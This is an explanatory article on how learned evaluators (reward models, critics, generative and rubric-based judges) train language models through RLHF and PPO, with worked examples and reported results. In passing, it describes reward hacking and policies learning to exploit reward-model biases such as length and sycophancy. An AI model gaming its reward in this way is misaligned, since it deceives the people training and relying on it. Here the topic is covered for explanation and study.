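# Training language models against learned evaluators: reward models and value functions

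## How a learned evaluator trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

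For some tasks, a fixed check such as an answer key for a sum or a set of unit tests for a program can supply the score. No such check exists for a summary or a short story, so developers train a second model to do the scoring. A learned evaluator is any trained model whose scores guide the training of another model. The two main kinds are reward models and value functions. A reward model scores the quality of a finished output, or of a finished step within one. A value function takes a partly written output and predicts the reward the finished output will receive. The best-known procedure that uses a learned evaluator is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's choices between answers.

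### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Text generation fits this description closely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), and its companion lectures treat the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. The language model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Taking an action appends the token to the text, which makes the new state. One complete output sampled this way is a rollout.

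Training a language model differs from teaching a robot to walk in two ways. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness in the text comes from the policy's sampling. The reward also normally comes once, at the end, for the whole answer. Most reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards relative to earlier ones, but RLHF implementations almost always leave discounting out because the goal is to improve the complete answer.

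A coarser description than the token-by-token one treats the whole answer as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes a set-up in which the model responds to a customer's prompt, the response gets a reward, and the episode ends. Both descriptions are correct, and real systems mix them. The token-by-token description matters when the training algorithm has to assign credit for a good score to individual tokens.

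### Making good tokens more likely

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $R(x,y)$ for the score. The goal is to raise the average score of the policy's own answers:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The awkward part is that changing $\theta$ changes which answers turn up, so the average shifts underneath the calculation. An identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, gets around this by turning the gradient of the average into an average that sampling can estimate. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the result is the policy gradient:

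$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes one token more likely in its context, multiplied by the score. The term moves the parameters in that direction if the score is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Scores larger in magnitude move them further.

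For example, suppose the policy has two possible next tokens, each with probability 0.5. It samples the first, and the answer scores +2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update to the two tokens' raw scores (logits) raises the first token's probability to about 0.55. If the answer had scored −2, the update would have lowered that probability to about 0.45.

The formula requires only the value of $R$ for each answer, not its gradient, so a unit test, a person or another neural network can supply that value.

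The raw rule is noisy, however. If every answer to a prompt scores between 2 and 3, each sampled answer gets a push upwards, the poor ones included, and the policy learns the difference only after many samples have averaged out. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state and not on the token chosen there. With a baseline of 2.5, the answer that scored 2 now counts as −0.5 and the one that scored 3 as +0.5. The subtraction leaves the average gradient where it was. Token probabilities always sum to one, so for any baseline $b(s)$,

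$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

What remains after the subtraction is the advantage: how much better a token or step turned out than the baseline predicted.

### Why train a model to do the scoring

People could in principle supply $R$ themselves, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can practically watch, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Hand-written scoring rules don't need people to watch, but they tend to capture the task poorly. In the paper's example, a robot must clean a table or scramble an egg, and a simple formula over its sensor readings will often reward behaviour that satisfies the formula without completing the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues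 instead collected a small number of human judgements, fitted a model to them, and used the model to do the rest of the scoring. On Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

Earlier researchers had trained summarisers and translators on ROUGE and BLEU, formulas that count overlapping words between an output and a reference text. In language too, though, formulas can be poor measures of what people want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) addressed tasks with this problem. Each training run used two million rollouts, which are outputs sampled from the model. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the reward model that scored all two million.

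The researchers also tested the substitution in a case where the right answer was known. They replaced the human with a classifier that rates text as positive or negative, and trained one policy directly on the classifier and another on a reward model fitted to a limited number of the classifier's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second policy did nearly as well as the first, which is good evidence that the method can recover a consistent preference. Human preferences are less consistent. On four-way comparisons, the researchers themselves picked the same option only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

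### Judging an answer and predicting one

Reward models and value functions are easy to confuse because they can be the same kind of network. Each is typically a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Developers read the reward model's number at the end of the answer and the value function's at every token.

They answer different questions, though. The reward model $r(x,y)$ concerns the text: how good is this answer? The value function concerns the text and the policy together:

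$$V^{\pi}(x,y_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{reward still to come}\mid x,\,y_{<t}\right]$$

Suppose a correct final answer to an algebra problem earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. If the current policy correctly completes a half-finished solution three times in ten, the value of that half-finished solution is 0.3. After a week of training, the policy may complete it correctly eight times in ten, and its value is then 0.8. The score for a correct finished solution is still 1. As Lambert puts it, the targets for a value function "change as the policy changes", so developers have to keep fitting it to fresh rollouts during training. The network that learns the value function is called the critic. The reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains.

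Their mistakes also do different damage. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers, since the reward model defines what counts as success. A critic that serves purely as a baseline has no such influence on the goal. By the identity above, a bad baseline leaves the average gradient alone and only makes it noisier. (That protection weakens once the algorithm uses the critic's predictions in place of rewards that have yet to arrive, as generalised advantage estimation does.)

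The critic often starts as a copy of the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a critic that starts from the reward model's parameters and is the same size as the policy. It shares no parameters with the policy, because early updates to a shared network could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues also started the critic from the reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic.

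### The penalty for drifting away

A policy trained on the reward model's score alone can wander into text unlike anything the reward model saw during its own training, where its scores mean little. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

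The logarithm compares how probable the answer is under the two models. Its average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is $\log 2\approx0.69$, and at $\beta=0.05$ that token reduces the reward by about 0.035. A token to which the policy gives a lower probability than the reference does increases the reward slightly.

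Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, they also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only style. The right coefficient has to be found by trial. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports testing coefficients between 0.01 and 0.05, then using 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. How well the penalty protects the true quality of the answers depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward.

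### One training step

The standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method in which one network acts and a critic predicts future reward. PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them.

| Model | What it does in the step | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
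| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Critic | Predicts the remaining reward at each token | Yes |

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores the finished answers, and the reference model computes the probability it assigns to each of their tokens. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. It then uses the critic's prediction at each position as the baseline.

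This example uses an invented four-token answer with a score of 1.2 and $\beta=0.05$. A token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, and its advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward at this token | Return | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.020 | 1.130 | 0.70 | +0.430 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.005 | 1.150 | 0.90 | +0.250 |
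| 3 | 0.80 | −0.040 | 1.145 | 0.65 | +0.495 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.185 | 1.185 | 1.10 | +0.085 |

The third token gets the largest push because the answer did much better than the critic had predicted at that point. The critic's prediction fell from 0.90 to 0.65 after the second token, which suggests that token was a poor choice. It still gets credit because this particular answer happened to end well. Better methods of assigning credit rely more on the critic.

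The algorithm then updates both learning networks. The critic moves its predictions towards the observed returns, usually by reducing the squared error. The policy follows the policy gradient with these advantages, subject to a limit on how far it may go. Generating text is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, typically two to four according to Lambert, in *Lecture 3*. After the first of these the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of writing, and maximises

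$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it and has a positive advantage. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, its term stops pushing once the probability passes 0.12. This limit applies to a single batch and starts afresh with the next one. The KL penalty, by contrast, always measures from the same frozen reference model, so it restrains the drift that builds up over a whole run. In the work of Ziegler and colleagues a run came to roughly 2,000 to 4,000 batches.

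### From actor-critic methods to verifiable rewards

Actor-critic methods go back to the 1980s. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used one to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, and in 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest form of the policy-gradient rule. Learning the reward itself from people became widely known in 2017 through the work of Christiano and colleagues. They trained their Atari players with an actor-critic algorithm, so their system used both a reward model and a value function. Researchers at OpenAI applied the approach to language models in 2019, for continuing stories and for summarising, and returned to summarisation with larger models in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a wide range of instructions, and their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which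 had 175 billion parameters and no such training. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained by much the same methods. Developers later turned to verifiable rewards, which come from a fixed check such as a unit test or an answer key. Lambert dates the name to his team's work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024, and credits DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with making the method popular. The policy-gradient algorithms stayed in use, but many developers dropped the KL penalty, the critic or both. DeepSeek still used reward models for general preferences in the final stage of R1's training, alongside fixed checks on reasoning problems.

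## Building the reward model

To build a reward model, developers use a language model to generate two or more answers to each prompt in a set, then have a person or another model judge which answer is better. They then train a network to give scores that agree with those choices.

### Collecting comparisons

People who couldn't write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better, and Lambert gives this as one of the main reasons preference data works so well. Labellers usually compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, while an eight-point scale forces a choice. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and record only which response was preferred.

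A reward model can learn from a comparison even if the preferred answer is bad. If both answers to a chemistry question are wrong, for example, it can learn from a preference for the less wrong one. The source of the answers matters more than their quality. Each language model has its own style of phrasing and layout, so the most useful comparisons are between answers from the policy itself or a closely related model.

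Labellers can provide more comparisons per prompt by ranking several answers to it. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when they were scattered through the dataset. The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over some six weeks, and expects quality problems to spoil more of the early batches than the later ones. Many teams have a language model compare answers instead. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model chooses between answers according to a written list of principles. Some pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a developer can label a correct solution as the winner over an incorrect one. To teach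 a model to obey a constraint, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g, a developer can generate one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then label the poem that followed the constraint as the winner.

### From choices to scores

The usual way of turning choices into scores comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives each item a hidden strength $p_i>0$. The probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

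$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

A neural network can output negative numbers, so reward models set $p_i=e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ leaves

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. For independent choices, the probability of the whole dataset is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per pair. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it is

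$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the labeller's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.5)\approx0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82\approx0.20$. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the probability would have been 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen score minus the rejected score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. Training therefore moves the two scores further apart in the first case, with a gradient of size 0.18, and closer together in the second, with a gradient of size 0.82.

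Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, because any constant added to both scores cancels out. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. An answer scoring 2.0 on one prompt therefore need not be better than an answer scoring 0.5 on another. This is not a problem for reinforcement learning, because adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt acts like a baseline and leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. The difference between two answers' scores on the same prompt determines the predicted odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred, and a gap of 1.5 corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1.

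The model also assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever other answers are on offer. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford textbook, describes differences between people as a key limit on this assumption. Even with only two answers, the model can't distinguish disagreement from indecision. If 60% of labellers firmly prefer a blunt answer and 40% firmly prefer a tactful one, the fitted gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. The gap would be the same if every labeller were nearly undecided and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. In both cases, the policy learns to favour the blunt answer for everyone.

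Developers have tried to train reward models on how much better one answer is than another, not just on which is better. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference in the loss function, so that an answer labeled clearly better also had to score clearly higher. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit diminish. Developers usually train for only one pass through the data because reward models tend to overfit with more.

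### A single number or a written judgement

The standard reward model outputs a single number through a small final layer called the scalar head. Scoring an answer this way takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the network and no text generation, but the score comes without an explanation.

A generative reward model is a language model that judges answers by writing an explanation followed by a verdict. Its prompt contains instructions for judging, the user's question and usually two answers. A capable general model can do this without special training. Developers can improve it by reinforcement learning on labelled pairs, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

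Written judgements take more computation, and verdicts on pairs still have to be converted into a score for each rollout. With eight rollouts per prompt, comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. Comparing each rollout with one fixed reference answer takes only eight.

The extra computation can make judgements more reliable. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes principles for the question at hand, uses them to criticise the answers, and then gives scores. Sampling several judgements and combining them by voting makes the result more accurate, whereas a scalar model returns the same number however often it runs. In one of the paper's case studies, a bias skewed a scalar model's scores and DeepSeek-GRM did better. In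 another, DeepSeek-GRM failed because it couldn't assess a claim about real-time data.

Neither scalar models nor generative judges always score higher on fixed sets of labelled pairs. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on seven test sets. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 68.7%, ahead of the paper's own 7-billion-parameter generative judge at 64.8%. At larger sizes, the paper's 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73.0%, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 76.5, well ahead of a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM at 65.2. Small scalar models are therefore hard to beat for the compute they use, and the case for generative judges is stronger at larger sizes.

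It is less clear that reasoning itself makes a judge better to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others output only A or B. A 32-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the pairs on which the judges trained. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model than the policy trained by the reasoning judge. With judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the peaks were 961 for the answer-only judge's policy and 803 for the reasoning judge's, on an Elo scale, which computes ratings from pairwise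 wins. By step 460, the reasoning judge's policy had fallen to 501.

This result is a reason not to choose a judge by accuracy alone, but it is only weak evidence against reasoning. The answer-only judges were trained by supervised learning on labelled verdicts and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so they differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model was also answer-only, which may have led it to favour policies trained by answer-only judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

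### Learning from written human feedback

A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that its reasoning was sound. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. When judges chose the right answer, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone. In one example, a judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and preferred one for its structure, while the human critic preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors. In mathematics, the researchers found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning, because guessing rarely succeeds when there are so many possible answers.

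Their remedy is to reward a judge for giving reasons that match a person's. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from the judge's critique and from the human one, and computes their overlap as an F1 score. F1 is high only if most of the judge's points appear in the human critique and most of the human's points appear in the judge's. The judge's reward is then

$$R=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the output format is invalid}\\0&\text{if the verdict is wrong}\\1+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[F_1>0.5]&\text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

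where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus for good reasons. A wrong verdict earns no bonus because it almost always comes with a flawed critique. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the overlap measure identified sound critiques with 86% accuracy. Asking GPT-5 mini directly whether a critique was correct gave 49%.

Most preference datasets contain verdicts but no written explanations. The researchers first tried giving the bonus only where a human critique existed and using plain verdict rewards for the rest. This did worse than using verdict rewards throughout, which they attributed to inconsistent rewards. They then trained a second evaluator, MetaRM, to supply the bonus for data without human critiques. MetaRM is a scalar model that reads the question, both answers and the judge's critique, and is trained to predict the reward $R$ by minimising squared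 error.

Training changes the judge's critiques, and a MetaRM trained only on the early ones gradually became less accurate. The researchers updated it at each training iteration by scoring the judge's newest critiques against the available human ones and training MetaRM on those scores before using it on the remaining data. The updated MetaRM stayed accurate, and using it worked about as well as having human critiques for the whole dataset, at least on data similar to its training set.

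With this training, the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.8%. The effect on a policy was larger. A policy trained with the new judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Language models decided those comparisons, so the results are indirect evidence of what people would prefer. Each training step for the 7-billion-parameter judge took 26% longer than with verdict rewards.

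### Scoring a checklist

Another way to make a judgement more reliable is to break it into small questions. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested this approach at Cohere under the name Soft-RLVR. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no requirements, $c_1,\dots,c_K$. During training, another language model, the verifier, checks the answer against each requirement. The reward is the share of requirements that it passes:

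$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v(x,y,c_k),\qquad v\in\{0,1\}$$

Suppose a user wants three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A rubric that counts these criteria equally gives 2/3 to an answer that meets the first two but uses "travel". A rubric can also grade each criterion on a scale and give some criteria more weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, has a judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4 and averages the grades, weighted by importance.

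Averaging the verifier's verdicts over a checklist of $K$ items reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4. If the verifier's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the checklist score is at most $1/(4K)$, or 1/24 for six items. The reduction is smaller if errors tend to occur together. The drawback of averaging is that an incomplete answer earns credit. If the user needs all six requirements met, an answer that meets five has failed, yet a perfect verifier would still give it 5/6.

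Dash and colleagues measured the error rates that determine whether this trade is worthwhile. When the open model GPT-OSS-20B judged one requirement at a time, it passed 87% of the requirements that an answer met and rejected 72% of those it didn't. When it gave one verdict on the whole answer, it passed only 48% of the answers that met every requirement and rejected 66% of the others. Suppose a prompt has six requirements and the errors are independent. At these rates, a complete answer gets an average checklist score of 0.87 and an answer missing one requirement gets 0.77. The gap is 0.10, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14. With the single verdict, the averages are 0.48 and 0.34, so the gap is slightly wider, but the standard deviation is about 0.5. A single checklist score therefore distinguishes the two answers more reliably. But it also gives the incomplete answer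 nearly nine-tenths of the complete answer's reward, on average.

The experiment trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on 56,339 prompts with requirements such as length limits and forbidden words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, most of them with five to eight items. The test was IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly. After 500 training steps, the IFEval score rose from 73.89 to 84.20 with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and to 85.00 with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Training on the exact rule-based checks raised it to 88.92. With the larger verifier, the learned reward gave about three-quarters of the improvement from exact checks, without access to the rules.

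A second set of runs, measured after 200 steps, varied the checklist and the verifier separately.

| Source of the checklist | IFEval with GPT-OSS-20B verifier | IFEval with GPT-OSS-120B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The prompts' true requirements | 85.90 | 86.58 |

Rule-based checks reached 87.20 at the same point. With the larger verifier, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true requirements added 2.6 points, and replacing the verifier with exact rules added only another 0.6. Most of the remaining loss came from the checklists. A weak enough verifier still ruins the method, however: when a fixed copy of the untrained Command R7B checked answers against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score ended at 73.83, slightly below where it began. (Soft-SVeRL itself, a variant in which the policy being trained also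 acts as verifier, needs extra safeguards.)

Whether a checklist beat a single verdict also depended on the verifier. The checklist scored higher with GPT-OSS-20B (84.20 to 80.80), but the single verdict was slightly ahead with GPT-OSS-120B (85.58 to 85.00). This fits the variance argument, because a better judge leaves less noise to average away. The setting also suited checklists unusually well, because the training prompts drew on the same 25 types of requirement as the test, and each type is a separate pass-or-fail item. The qualities of a good short story are much harder to divide into such items.

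Since the verifier matters, it can be worth training too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several stronger models grade each answer on every criterion, then rewards the verifier for matching their median grade and for producing output in the right format.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A checklist divides a judgement by requirement. For a long mathematical argument, it can be more useful to divide it by step. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was correct, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two cancelling mistakes counts as a success. A process reward model scores each step. People label the steps in a set of solutions as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label at the end of each step. With two labels, $z_i=1$ for a correct step and $z_i=0$ for an incorrect one, the loss for a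 solution with $m$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[z_i\log q_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

where $q_i$ is the predicted probability that step $i$ is correct, given the prompt and the steps before it.

Step scores show where a solution went wrong, which a single score at the end cannot do. They are also expensive, because someone has to read and label every step, a cost that *VerifyBench* (2025) names as the main drawback of these models. A cheaper method is to stop the solution after step $i$, let the policy finish it $n$ times, and use the share of correct endings as the step's label:

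$$\hat z_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each $R_j$ is a sample of the reward that the current policy obtains from this point, so as $n$ grows, the average approaches the expected reward, which is by definition the value function $V^\pi$. The label therefore estimates the policy's chance of success after the step, not whether the step is valid.

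When a step's label is the fraction of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, a wrong step can get a higher label than a correct one. Suppose a solution to $3x+5=20$ contains the incorrect line $3x=25$. If the policy checks its work and recovers in six continuations out of eight, the label is 0.75. On a harder problem, a valid substitution may lead to an integral that the policy completes only once in eight attempts, so its label is 0.125. A process reward model trained on these labels would learn to score the mistake above the valid step. The valid step's label would also rise as the policy improved, even though the step stayed the same. Rounding the label up to 1 whenever any continuation succeeds doesn't solve the problem, because the false line about $3x$ would still be marked correct.

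Sampled labels can show which steps help a particular policy reach the answer, but a person or judge has to examine the steps themselves to check that the argument is sound.

Some outcome reward models predict, at every token, whether the final answer will be correct. Such a model learns the success rate of whichever policy wrote its training solutions, so it estimates that policy's value function. As Lambert explains, it differs from a critic in practice because it learns from a fixed set of labels, while a critic keeps learning from the current policy's rollouts.

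### What developers report using

In recent reports, developers that release their models' weights favour fixed rules where an exact check exists and generative judges for most other tasks. DeepSeek's earlier approach, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), used rules for mathematics and code, plus a reward model trained on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped scalar reward models altogether. It scores hard-to-verify tasks with rubrics, using the policy network itself as a generative judge. DeepSeek says this makes scoring more robust and greatly reduces the need for human labels.

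For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge. The training data were HelpSteer3, chat comparisons from a public website, and synthetic safety data. NVIDIA cited earlier research in which generative judges generalised better than Bradley-Terry models and so lowered the risk of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without doing what the scores are meant to reward. Accuracy on fixed pairs does not test that advantage directly. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used the same Qwen3 model, also trained as a judge, to compare every pair of rollouts for a prompt.

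StepFun, a Chinese developer, chose the less compute-intensive arrangement for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), in which a generative judge compares each answer with a fixed reference. For research reports, a judge with a rubric marks each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The judge's training loss still resembles the Bradley-Terry loss. In a 200-step test, adding a MetaRM to the judge improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models.

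## Testing the reward model before training on it

Testing a reward model takes far less compute than a failed training run. The basic test is accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons that labellers made but developers kept out of the training data. The model gets a pair right when it scores the labeller's choice above the other answer, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

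The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is usually well below 100%, because people disagree. If 70% of labellers prefer one answer and 30% the other, a model that always picks the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen labeller only 70% of the time. An accuracy of 72% may therefore be excellent on hard pairs and poor on easy ones, so developers need to know how often people agree on the same pairs. They should also keep all pairs from a test prompt out of the training data. Pairs taken from one ranking share answers, so a test pair from a training prompt may contain an answer the model has already learned to score.

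Lambert's *Reward Modeling* suggests testing on 50 to 200 examples while tuning. With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval is about six points either way, which is enough to catch a broken model but not to rank two good ones. With 2,000 pairs, the interval narrows to about two points either way.

### Public benchmarks

RewardBench was the first public benchmark for reward models, and many specialised ones have followed. Lambert lists benchmarks that cover subtle errors and style (RM-Bench), reworded inputs (reWordBench), languages other than English (M-RewardBench), mistakes in mathematical steps (ProcessBench) and agents that operate computers (CUARewardBench).

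Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025 and found that models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. If a model had an independent 90% chance of ranking the good answer above each bad one, it would pick the good answer only 73% of the time.

A score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it came from. For a developer with a particular use in mind, the result on the category closest to that use matters more than the average.

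### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher. A Bradley-Terry model also predicts how often people will prefer that answer, and it is well calibrated if those predictions match people's choices. Developers check this by grouping held-out pairs by predicted probability and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of pairs in which the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer.

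As in the earlier example, a score gap of 1.5 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 82% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident, and the gap should have been $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. Dividing the scores by about 1.8 would correct the prediction for pairs with this gap without changing the model's accuracy.

The size of the gaps between scores matters once training starts. Doubling every score has the same effect on the balance between reward and KL penalty as halving $\beta$, so training against an overconfident reward model moves the policy further from the reference model than the developers intended.

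### Matched pairs

A reward model can also rank answers correctly for the wrong reason. Long answers often contain more information, so a model that scores answers only by length will still rank many pairs correctly. To test for this, researchers build pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length, and as little else as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, using 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, formatting and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be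 specific.

GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because any rewrite also picks up other traits of the model that produced it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness, which required expertise.

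The study measures how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature and how often its choice differs from the human majority's. It calls the second measure miscalibration, although this is not calibration in the sense above. The researchers tested four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

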